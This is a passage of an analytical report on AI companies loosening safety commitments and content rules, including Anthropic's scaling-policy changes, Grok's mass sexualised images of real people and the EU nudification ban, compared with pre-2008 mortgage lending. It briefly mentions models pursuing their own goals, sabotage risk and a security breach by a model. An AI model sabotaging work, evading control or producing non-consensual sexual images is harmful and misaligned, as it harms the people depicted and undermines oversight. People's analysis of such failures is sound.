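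Two later changes made thresholds harder to reach. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model previously reached it if it could significantly help teams with expert support, but now it must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Version 3.4, in July, revised the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic intends to match its definition of "highly capable". A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. For example, if computing power and better methods normally multiplied the effective scale of AI development by nine each year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. If AI did most of the research but a chip shortage kept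 the yearly increase at nine times, the second test would not be met, because Anthropic wants it to detect runaway acceleration. On that test alone, neither promise to delay would apply.

Version 3.4, which appears to be the latest, also reduced the number of employees who must see the full Risk Reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic has continued to update the roadmap separately, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October edition includes plans for policy proposals on the speed of AI research.

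### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with some successes. It pushed staff to build better filters against weapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act.

That hope failed partly because it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards were also more than any one company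 could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged in a report that the highest level of protection against theft was "currently not possible".

Anthropic concluded that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

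However, Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It acted on a prediction about how rivals would behave, not because it had paused and lost ground. This is much like the earlier example of the company that loosened after becoming less confident in its rival's restraint. Anthropic also did not point to any particular loosening by a rival, so the change was a competitive response only in a weak sense.

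Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does not think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity, whatever that company had promised. If he is right, the old promise did little to restrain those rivals, and withdrawing it gave them little new reason to loosen their own restrictions.

### Was the promise worth keeping?

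Critics say that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it began to matter, and the dates support them. If a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

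The immediate effect was small, since crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The higher thresholds were a bigger problem. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to prepare in time without a pause, possibly of years, or something equally restrictive. Anthropic does not really dispute the point about timing, and says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

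Defenders of the withdrawal answer that a promise the company was never going to keep had little value and did some harm. A company that must stop work when its model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for competitors when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, though their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative".

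Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. He argues that people relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, among companies and with governments. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones.

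Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, accepts part of this. He says the early text and many employees' statements presented a "much more ironclad view" than was justified, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He thinks people joined Anthropic more because of an earlier impression that it would not push AI capabilities forward.

Williams and Freund also disagree with Karnofsky about what a pause would have achieved. Williams and Freund think that stopping work would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. They expect a report that admits a high risk while defending the release to attract less attention. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate, pausing alone would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped rivals raise money and hire. No leading company has paused long enough to test either view.

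Even if Karnofsky is right, his argument only explains why Anthropic would not promise a pause lasting years. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or requiring board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. The defence of version 3.0 does not explain why it contains so few such commitments.

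### A delay without a promise

Nine months later, Anthropic did hold back a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so the company seems to have made this decision outside its formal promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

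The delay shows that Anthropic can be willing to pause without being required to, but it is a modest test. Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt it. Six weeks is short, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. A company that expects a delay to raise its share price has a reason to wait even without a promise, so the old commitment would have mattered most when waiting hurt the company.

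### Did the Pentagon dispute cause the change?

Anthropic released version 3.0 on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* attributed the change to the Pentagon's pressure, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols* said it was "hard not to read the change in that light". Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* cited a source who said the change was unrelated to that pressure.

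Hegseth's ultimatum came too late to have caused the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the new roadmap's goals to 19 February, five days before the ultimatum. Thomas says that staff could follow discussion of a similar policy from January 2025 and that drafts close to the final one had circulated widely for at least three months. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions until autumn 2025.

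The change also did not give the Pentagon anything it had asked for. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in mid-February that the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had stalled over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers neither issue, and Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms two days after publishing the new version.

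The dispute could still have affected the final timing, since Mowshowitz was told that the board had approved the changes only "very recently". The two are also loosely connected because Anthropic named the government's reluctance to regulate AI as one reason for the change, and the same administration was pressing the company to drop its limits on military use. But that reluctance affected every American developer, so responding to it was not a concession to one customer.

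### Did rivals follow?

Several rivals had made promises similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that it will halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Meta said in its first framework that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Google said only that it might put development on hold.

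Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken such commitments without adding anything in return. There is little sign of this so far. Google and Meta both published new frameworks in April 2026, soon enough that they could have been responding to Anthropic, but on paper each was stricter in places than the one it replaced. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after a security breach by one of its models.

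Rivals may have had less need to follow than Anthropic's critics supposed. OpenAI could already use its competitor clause without withdrawing its promise to halt, and Google had never firmly promised to stop. The rivals' leaders may also have concluded separately that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested this.

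Zhu's comparison found that safety frameworks across the industry weakened in other ways, but that pattern began in 2024, so version 3.0 cannot have started it. If OpenAI drops its promise to halt in its forthcoming framework and gives the same reasons as Anthropic, the case that Anthropic's change influenced its rivals will be much stronger.

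## Did looser rules on sexual content, images of real people and political campaigning spread?

Looser rules in these areas mostly did not spread. OpenAI announced plans for erotica three months after xAI launched sexualised chatbot characters, but dropped the plans before launch. When Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, xAI's main rivals kept refusing such requests, and xAI added limits under pressure from regulators. Anthropic relaxed its rules on political campaigning twice, and OpenAI kept its own ban after the first change. No single buyer could demand the same terms from every company in these cases, as the Pentagon could in the military ones.

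| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed images of adult public figures unless they opt out | Preventing real harm instead of refusing whole topics | Stricter consent rules for its video app in September |
| July 2025 | xAI | Launched sexualised companion characters | Promoted as a new feature | Anthropic, Google and Microsoft kept their limits |
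| September 2025 | Anthropic | Allowed ordinary campaign and lobbying content | The old ban blocked legitimate political work | OpenAI kept its ban in October |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Planned erotica for verified adults | Treating adults like adults | Shelved in March 2026 |
| January 2026 | xAI | Restricted sexualised edits of real people's photos | Preventing abuse and complying with local law | EU ban from December |
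| November 2026 | Anthropic | Ended its blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting | Model capabilities and customer feedback | Too early to tell |

### Sexual content

In July 2025, xAI gave paying Grok users animated companions. The best known, Ani, flirted with users, who could unlock a version in lingerie by talking to the character for long enough. In August, xAI added a "Spicy" setting that let its image and video generator produce nudity. xAI's published policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and sexual material involving children, but the company had no general ban on adult sexual content to repeal.

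On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that the company would loosen its existing restrictions and let ChatGPT offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. In his post, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, noted that the company was already under scrutiny over the chatbot's effects on its users. According to the technology news site Parameter, the plan covered only text, so explicit images, audio and video would have stayed off limits.

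xAI was probably not the original reason for the plan. OpenAI had said in May 2024, more than a year before xAI launched Ani, that it was exploring whether to allow sexual content in suitable settings. In August 2025, when an interviewer asked Altman for a decision that had put the world's interests ahead of winning, he answered that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. He clearly knew what xAI was selling, and it may have affected the timing of his announcement two months later. 404 Media pointed to a different commercial motive, OpenAI's reported losses.

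OpenAI postponed the launch twice. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company was turning to work that was "a higher priority for more users", but still believed in the principle. In late March 2026 OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that all three groups had objected. TechSpot reported that OpenAI attributed the decision to a change of focus, the same reason it gave for closing its Sora video app that week. Both accounts could be true, because a company cutting products has little reason to keep one that its staff and investors dislike.

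Anthropic, Google and Microsoft kept their limits on sexual content. Anthropic still forbids customers to "engage in erotic chats" under the policy that took effect in November 2026. Google's rules for its AI products prohibit content made for sexual gratification. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, said in October 2025 that Microsoft would not provide simulated erotica. Meta had loosened its rules before xAI launched its companions. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. That August, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that let Meta's chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage.

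### Images of real people

OpenAI relaxed its image rules in March 2025, when it built a new image generator into ChatGPT. Its earlier generator had refused requests that named a public figure. The new one could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. Limits on nudity and violence were tighter for pictures of real people. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect.

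xAI had released an image generator with few limits on public figures in August 2024, so OpenAI was moving in xAI's direction, though it did not cite xAI as a reason. Google was more careful at first. When Gemini resumed making pictures of people that same month, Google still ruled out realistic images of identifiable individuals. OpenAI itself was stricter about video, and its Sora app required living people to opt in before others could use their likeness.

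None of these companies openly allowed sexual images of real people without their consent. But in late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, found that they could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothes, and get the picture as a public post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. xAI had not changed its written rule on such images, but its practice was far looser.

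Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission each opened an investigation. xAI first limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, which critics said turned the abuse into a paid service. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people on X to show them in revealing clothes, and would block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after these changes found that it still often complied with such requests, even when they said the person in the photo had not agreed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests.

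### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Commission's late-2025 plan to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, did not include a ban on tools that digitally undress people. The European Parliament added one in spring 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May. The ban began to apply on 2 December.

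The AI Act ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two tests for developers. A system is illegal if its purpose is to make such material. It is also illegal if the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes.

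Suppose Halden sells a general photo editor designed for holiday pictures. The editor is illegal if it has no working filter and a user can undress a colleague in a photo by typing one sentence. One user's elaborate workaround does not make it illegal if Halden has a reliable filter and fixes reported weaknesses. The second test could therefore apply to a product like Grok. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises makers of general image, video and audio models to filter both their training data and users' requests. The ban does not cover written erotica or pictures of invented adults, so OpenAI's abandoned plan would not have broken it.

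AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, had warned in April that a ban might make open-source developers liable for other people's misuse even if they had taken sensible precautions. The condition about safeguards addresses part of this concern. But the law also expects developers to correct reported misuse, which they can hardly do once a model is running on someone else's computer. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's existing procedure for adding prohibitions.

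Enforcement began slowly. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect. Together, the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

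Small sites also face lower maximum fines. The maximum is normally €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which help people find these sites, what they do to stop the tools from spreading.

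### Political campaigning

Anthropic started with one of the strictest rules on campaigning. Its June 2024 policy barred customers from using Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and the company repeated the ban on campaigning and lobbying in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), before that year's presidential election.

Anthropic loosened its blanket ban on campaign material in two steps. From September 2025, customers could write such material as long as it was not deceptive or disruptive and did not involve targeting voters. Anthropic said users had found the ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. It also said that by April 2026 it counted requests for campaign content as legitimate in its election tests, so a model that refused one would lose marks.

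The second step removed the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as Rijo quotes it. A campaign can now give Claude a voter list and ask it to write each person a different letter based on their age, party registration and past donations, as long as the letters are truthful and the campaign signs them. It still may not use Claude to pose as a neighbour, give voters a false polling date, or track their online activities without consent. A year earlier, Anthropic had kept the ban as part of an approach meant to prevent "misleading or invasive" activity. Some recipients would still find a truthful letter based on their donation history invasive.

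Anthropic announced the change on 8 October under the heading "Refocusing our elections section". It cited its models' growing capabilities and customer feedback as reasons for the policy update as a whole. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, described the same update as a tightening of election policy ahead of the midterms. That description has some basis, because the update created a separate section against deceptive campaigns, including networks of fake sites meant to influence search engines and AI answers. But Anthropic acknowledged that several parts of its policy already prohibited fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

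The update tightened other rules more clearly. Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and the equipment's safety limits must not depend on Claude. Neither change replaces the protection that the targeting ban gave voters.

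The new policy took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections, so there is no evidence yet of how campaigns will use it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, which would be roughly five in its sample of 250,000. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) also described misuse as rare. Both posts mainly cover use of the Claude.ai app. A firm writing to a million voters would more likely connect its own software to the model, and one such customer could matter more than thousands of individual chats.

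OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's first step. It rewrote its usage policies in October 2025, six weeks after Anthropic's change took effect, and still prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. The image company Midjourney has also barred pictures for political campaigns, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. Google's generative AI policy had no general ban on campaigning, but it prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes. Google's separate advertising rules, announced in 2019, limited election advertisers to targeting people by age, gender and postcode. Anthropic therefore moved away from OpenAI's position and closer to Google's, though it didn't mention either company.

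### Why the outcomes differed

Visible victims and the law best explain why xAI put new limits on Grok's images. The women in the pictures could show the public the images Grok had made of them, and many countries already had laws against some of these images. One of xAI's limits depended on whether the images were illegal in the user's country. With political targeting, nobody is in a similar position to complain, because a voter who receives a personalised letter may not know that AI wrote it or what the campaign told other people.

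Neither factor explains why OpenAI gave up on erotica. It was legal for adults in OpenAI's main markets, and it had harmed no one because it never launched. The reported opposition came from people whose support the company needed. OpenAI had also begun testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and many advertisers avoid sexual material, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

App stores and payment firms seem to have constrained xAI less than their power would suggest. Three US senators asked Apple and Google in January to remove X and Grok from their stores, but both apps stayed available, and there is no public sign that card companies cut xAI off. Smaller companies are less able to resist such pressure. Civitai, a site where people share image-making models, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025, citing payment companies' demands as well as new laws.

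The commercial rewards also differed. A company that refused the Pentagon's terms could immediately lose a large customer to a rival, while one that refused to sell erotica lost at most some subscribers and kept a product that schools and employers could accept. Unlike the first loosening in the debt-collection example, Grok's images seem to have made it harder for other companies to follow, because they led to a law that makes the same conduct more expensive for every company that sells in Europe.

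## What does the decline of mortgage lending standards before 2008 show?

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lenders relaxed their rules one after another. Investigators later obtained internal documents of a kind missing for most of the AI cases. The documents show lenders adopting their rivals' looser rules while their own staff warned of the danger. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline in standards this copying explains.

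### How lenders passed on the risk

Underwriting standards are the rules a lender uses to decide who may borrow, how much, and on what evidence. A strict lender might require a 20% deposit, several months of payslips and a good record of repaying debts. During the housing boom, many lenders accepted smaller deposits and made more low-documentation loans, which require little or no proof of income. They also made more subprime loans, for people with blemished credit records, and more "Alt-A" loans, which departed from the usual standards in some other way.

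Lenders sold many of these loans instead of keeping them. In securitisation, a bank buys thousands of mortgages, pools them and sells investors the right to receive the borrowers' payments. Suppose a lender earns $4,000 in fees on a $200,000 loan and sells the loan a month later. If the borrower stops paying after two years, the investors take the loss and the lender keeps its fees. The lender still has a reputation to protect, and it may have to buy back a loan that breaks the terms of the sale. But it has less reason to check the borrower's income than a lender that keeps the loan. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded that nobody in this chain had "enough skin in the game", meaning enough of their own money at risk.

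Rising house prices hid bad lending decisions. Suppose a borrower who can't afford the payments has borrowed the full $200,000 price of a house. If prices rise by 10% a year, the house is worth $242,000 after two years, so the borrower can sell it and repay everything. If prices fall by 10% a year, it is worth $162,000, and the investors lose at least $38,000. The lender's decision was equally bad in both cases, but in the first its records show a loan repaid in full. While prices rose, a lender that had relaxed its rules could conclude from its results that the old rules had been too strict.

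### Countrywide's "supermarket"

Countrywide was one of the largest US mortgage lenders. The securities regulator, the SEC (2009), sued three former Countrywide executives, including the founder, Angelo Mozilo, for misleading investors about the risks the company was taking. According to the complaint, Countrywide had a "supermarket" strategy of widening its underwriting guidelines to match any product a competitor offered. In a speech about the case, the SEC said Countrywide matched competitors' loans, including those from subprime specialists, even when those loans fell outside its own written guidelines.

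Such a policy resembles a competitor clause that sets no minimum, like OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to.

A company that matches its rivals' loosest rules can end up with looser rules than any of them. Suppose one lender requires no deposit but checks every borrower's income, while another accepts unproven incomes but requires a 20% deposit. A third lender that matches both offers and lets customers combine them will lend to people with no deposit and no proof of income, whom both of the others would refuse. The SEC alleged that Countrywide combined risks in this way, giving loans with reduced documentation to borrowers who had poor credit scores and little or no equity in their homes.

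Mozilo seems to have understood the danger. In internal emails quoted in the complaint, he called one profitable subprime product "toxic" and wrote that the company was "flying blind" on a loan that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. He repeatedly urged Countrywide to sell all its loans of that type. Yet by the end of 2006 Countrywide's guidelines were at least as loose as they had ever been, and it was making more exceptions to them, even though loans made as exceptions defaulted more often.

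These were the regulator's allegations in a civil case that ended in a settlement, according to SEC Actions' *The Countrywide Settlement*. National Mortgage News quoted Mozilo's lawyer, who called the charges "baseless" and said that the market had understood the company's risks. That defense addresses the charge of deceiving investors but doesn't dispute that Countrywide matched its competitors.

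### Fannie Mae's two choices

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders and guarantees the payments to investors. In the years before the crisis, it belonged to shareholders but had a public mission to support home ownership. Lenders had to meet its standards to sell to it, which gave it some of a regulator's influence. But lenders increasingly had other buyers. When Countrywide, Fannie Mae's biggest source of mortgages, loosened its lending criteria, Fannie Mae refused the new loans, and Countrywide sold a growing share of its loans to others.

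*All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes the debate that followed at Fannie Mae. In June 2005 Thomas Lund, who ran the company's business in loans for single-family homes, told fellow executives that they faced "two stark choices". They could "stay the course", which would preserve the quality of Fannie Mae's loans but lose it revenue, market share and important customers, or they could "meet the market where the market is". Lund listed the dangers of the second choice, including a possible housing bubble, the company's inexperience with the new risks, and prices too low to cover them.

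Citibank then told the board that staying the course was not an option. Citibank was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie Mae and stood to benefit if the company bought more kinds of loan. The board chose to stay the course for the time being while preparing to compete in riskier loans, but internal reports show that Fannie Mae had already begun to buy more of them by September. The following January, its chief financial officer, Robert Levin, proposed to "increase our penetration into subprime", and the board agreed within weeks.

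Daniel Mudd, Fannie Mae's chief executive at the time, later told the inquiry's staff that the company's market share had fallen from the mid-50s to the mid-to-high 20s in percentage terms, according to notes of the interview in *Memorandum for the Record* (Morain, 2010). In testimony reported by DS News, he said it had fallen from about 40% to nearly 20%. On either account, Fannie Mae lost about half its share. Customers told Mudd that Fannie Mae had to buy a wider range of loans to keep their business. He did not remember an ultimatum from Mozilo, and thought one would have been unnecessary because everybody knew that lenders could sell to someone else. In his written testimony, Mudd (2010) said that Fannie Mae and its sister company, Freddie Mac, had to "deal with the market as it was".

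This case is better evidence of a competitive response than any of the AI cases. Fannie Mae lost business to rivals with looser standards. Its executives discussed the cost of keeping the company's own standards, then loosened them. Rivals' behaviour also affected how the company judged the danger. Mark Winer, who modelled its fees, warned that it was charging too little for the risk in Alt-A loans. He recalled that Levin asked him why he thought he was right "and everyone else is wrong".

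Government policy is a competing explanation. Federal housing goals required that a certain share of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought be loans to low- and middle-income borrowers, and officials raised the goals during the same period. Wallison, a member of the commission who dissented from its report, argued that competition for borrowers who counted towards the goals had driven standards down. If he was right, the main pressure on lenders was a government policy that affected them all. Courthouse News reported that Levin, too, told the inquiry that the goals were higher than "what our market was naturally producing".

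The inquiry's majority found that the goals had contributed only marginally. It asked dozens of regulators and current and former Fannie Mae employees, and all but two denied that the goals were the main reason for buying riskier loans. The employees' answers are somewhat credible because they could easily have blamed the government. The goals probably added to the pressure, but Lund's presentation shows that losing customers and market share was a separate, serious concern.

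Fannie Mae's loosening also contributed less to the crisis than the debate might suggest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "followed rather than led" private lenders and were not a primary cause. A company that follows its competitors can relax its standards a great deal and still remain more careful than they are. Among borrowers with similarly low credit scores, the two companies' loans were far less likely to be in serious arrears than loans securitised by other firms.

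### Why the checks failed

Before buying a pool of mortgages, a bank could hire specialists to examine a sample. Clayton Holdings, a major provider of such reviews, rejected 28% of the loans it examined between January 2006 and June 2007. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the banks accepted 39% of the rejected loans anyway, or about 11% of all the loans Clayton examined.

Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, told the inquiry that banks often did this to keep a lender's business. If a bank kept refusing a lender's loans, the lender could sell them to the bank's competitors. Like Fannie Mae, the banks were therefore under pressure from their suppliers because other buyers were less demanding.

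Vicki Beal, a Clayton vice president, said some banks had added stricter rules of their own, so more loans failed the first review and more passed when the bank looked again. This more innocent explanation may account for part of the 39%, but not for why banks didn't tell investors how few loans they had sampled or how many rejected loans they had accepted. If a bank sampled 1,000 loans at random from a pool of 10,000, about 2,520 of the other 9,000 would probably have failed the same review, but they would have stayed in the pool unexamined.

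Rating agencies, which grade the safety of investments, could have used Clayton's results to give careless banks lower ratings. Johnson said he offered the agencies the data and they thought it was "great" but didn't want it. He believed they would have lost business by giving lower ratings, since the firms that created the securities also paid for the ratings.

Fannie Mae's regulator had no such conflict of interest, but it did little more. Every year it noted the growth in risky purchases but never told the company to stop. Its reports described the company's capital as adequate until shortly before the government took control of it in September 2008.

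### What the statistical studies found

Documents from a few companies can't show what drove standards across thousands of lenders. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2007) studied the wider market by comparing areas of the United States. Standards fell more where lending and house prices had grown faster, and where lenders securitised more of their loans. The arrival of large new lenders also triggered declines. A later working paper by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues reported that new lenders contributed to the decline even after allowing for house prices, securitisation and other economic conditions.

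This fits the idea that a careful lender relaxes its rules when a less careful one moves into its area. But new lenders may also choose places where standards are already slipping and loans are easy to sell. The researchers ran several tests meant to account for this reverse causation, so it is less likely to explain the whole result.

The journal version, *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), instead links the crisis mainly to rapid growth in the demand for credit. Lenders in areas with fast-growing demand refused a smaller share of applicants. That alone could mean that the applicants were better, but these lenders also gave less weight to the ratio of loan size to income, which points to looser standards. Such demand is a common cause, because if a town's lenders all face a rush of applicants, each may relax its rules without paying attention to the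 others.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used data on securitised subprime loans to study whether lenders became careless because they could sell their loans. They argued that a rule of thumb about credit scores made buyers much more willing to take loans to people who scored above 620 than to people just below. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so if lenders examined both with the same care, the two groups should default at about the same rate. But loans just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often.

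Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had examined the easily sold loans less carefully. They also reported that the gap appeared only where a lender's own enquiries could reveal something the credit score did not, such as whether a borrower's job was secure. This is what one would expect if differences in lenders' effort caused the gap.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, dispute that the cutoff at a credit score of 620 came from a rule for securitising loans. They trace it to guidelines for assessing borrowers. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* explains that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had published research in the 1990s linking about half of all defaults to scores below 620. If lenders responded by examining everyone below that score more closely, they would turn away more of the risky applicants who scored 619, and those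 they accepted would be safer than the borrowers who scored 621. Defaults would then jump at 620 even if the lenders kept every loan.

Bubb and Kaufman also found that lenders changed how carefully they examined borrowers at such cutoffs even where the chance of securitising the loan stayed the same. According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis wrongly combined loans sold to private banks with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. In the 2014 paper, Bubb and Kaufman still concluded that the cutoffs cannot show how securitisation affected lenders' care. Even if they are right, that does not show that selling loans was harmless.

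The history of securitisation is another reason for doubt. According to industry figures, 65.3% of new mortgage lending was securitised in 1993 and 67.6% in 2006. Lenders were selling most of their loans long before the boom, so the ability to sell alone can't explain why standards fell when they did. However, the buyers had changed, and the private banks that took business from Fannie Mae bought loans that it would have refused.

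Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, attribute the mortgage crisis much more to beliefs about house prices than to incentives. They argue that most people made reasonable decisions given a mistaken belief that prices would keep rising, and they reject the popular account in which financial insiders deceived borrowers and investors. They add that securitisation and other financial inventions explain that belief no better than they explain the Dutch tulip bubble 400 years ago.

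The banks' own losses support the view that they believed their mortgages were sound. A bank that knew its mortgages were bad would have sold as many as it could. But the investment bank Lehman Brothers kept buying property assets as the market turned, and Merrill Lynch discovered that it held billions of dollars in mortgage securities it had thought especially safe. Even so, the inquiry found that pay schemes often rewarded quick deals, so an individual banker could gain from a loan that was bad for the bank.

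Optimism may explain why investors wanted so many risky loans, but it is a weaker explanation of why Fannie Mae bought them. Lund warned of a possible bubble at the meeting where he set out the two choices, and the company followed the market anyway. Competition explains why it did so even though its executives were less optimistic.

The economist quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* made a different objection to Foote and colleagues, arguing that ordinary families had no good way to forecast house prices and that professional investors' being wrong too "does not absolve mortgage regulators from blame". Foote and colleagues also think something could have been done. According to VHFA, a housing finance agency, they want financial institutions to be able to survive a serious shock, such as a 20% fall in house prices. That safeguard works whether bad loans come from greed, competition or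 honest mistakes.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

People remember the mortgage case because it ended in disaster. Competing companies often relax their rules without causing a crisis, and investigators rarely read those companies' emails. The mortgage case can therefore show how competition may weaken a company's standards, but not how often this happens or how likely AI companies are to end up with a comparable disaster. The comparison also fits some features of the AI industry better than others.

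| Feature | Mortgages before 2008 | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Borrowers, investors, and banks that kept some of the risk | The company in part, its customers, and people outside the market |
| When failure shows | Often only after house prices stopped rising | Within days for public images, but possibly much later for rare dangers |
| Competitors | Many lenders, with new ones entering | A few leading developers |
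| Measuring standards | Deposits, credit scores, documents and defaults | Few figures that outsiders can compare |
| Outside checks | Regulators with legal powers, and rating agencies | Some disclosure laws, voluntary government tests and outside evaluators |

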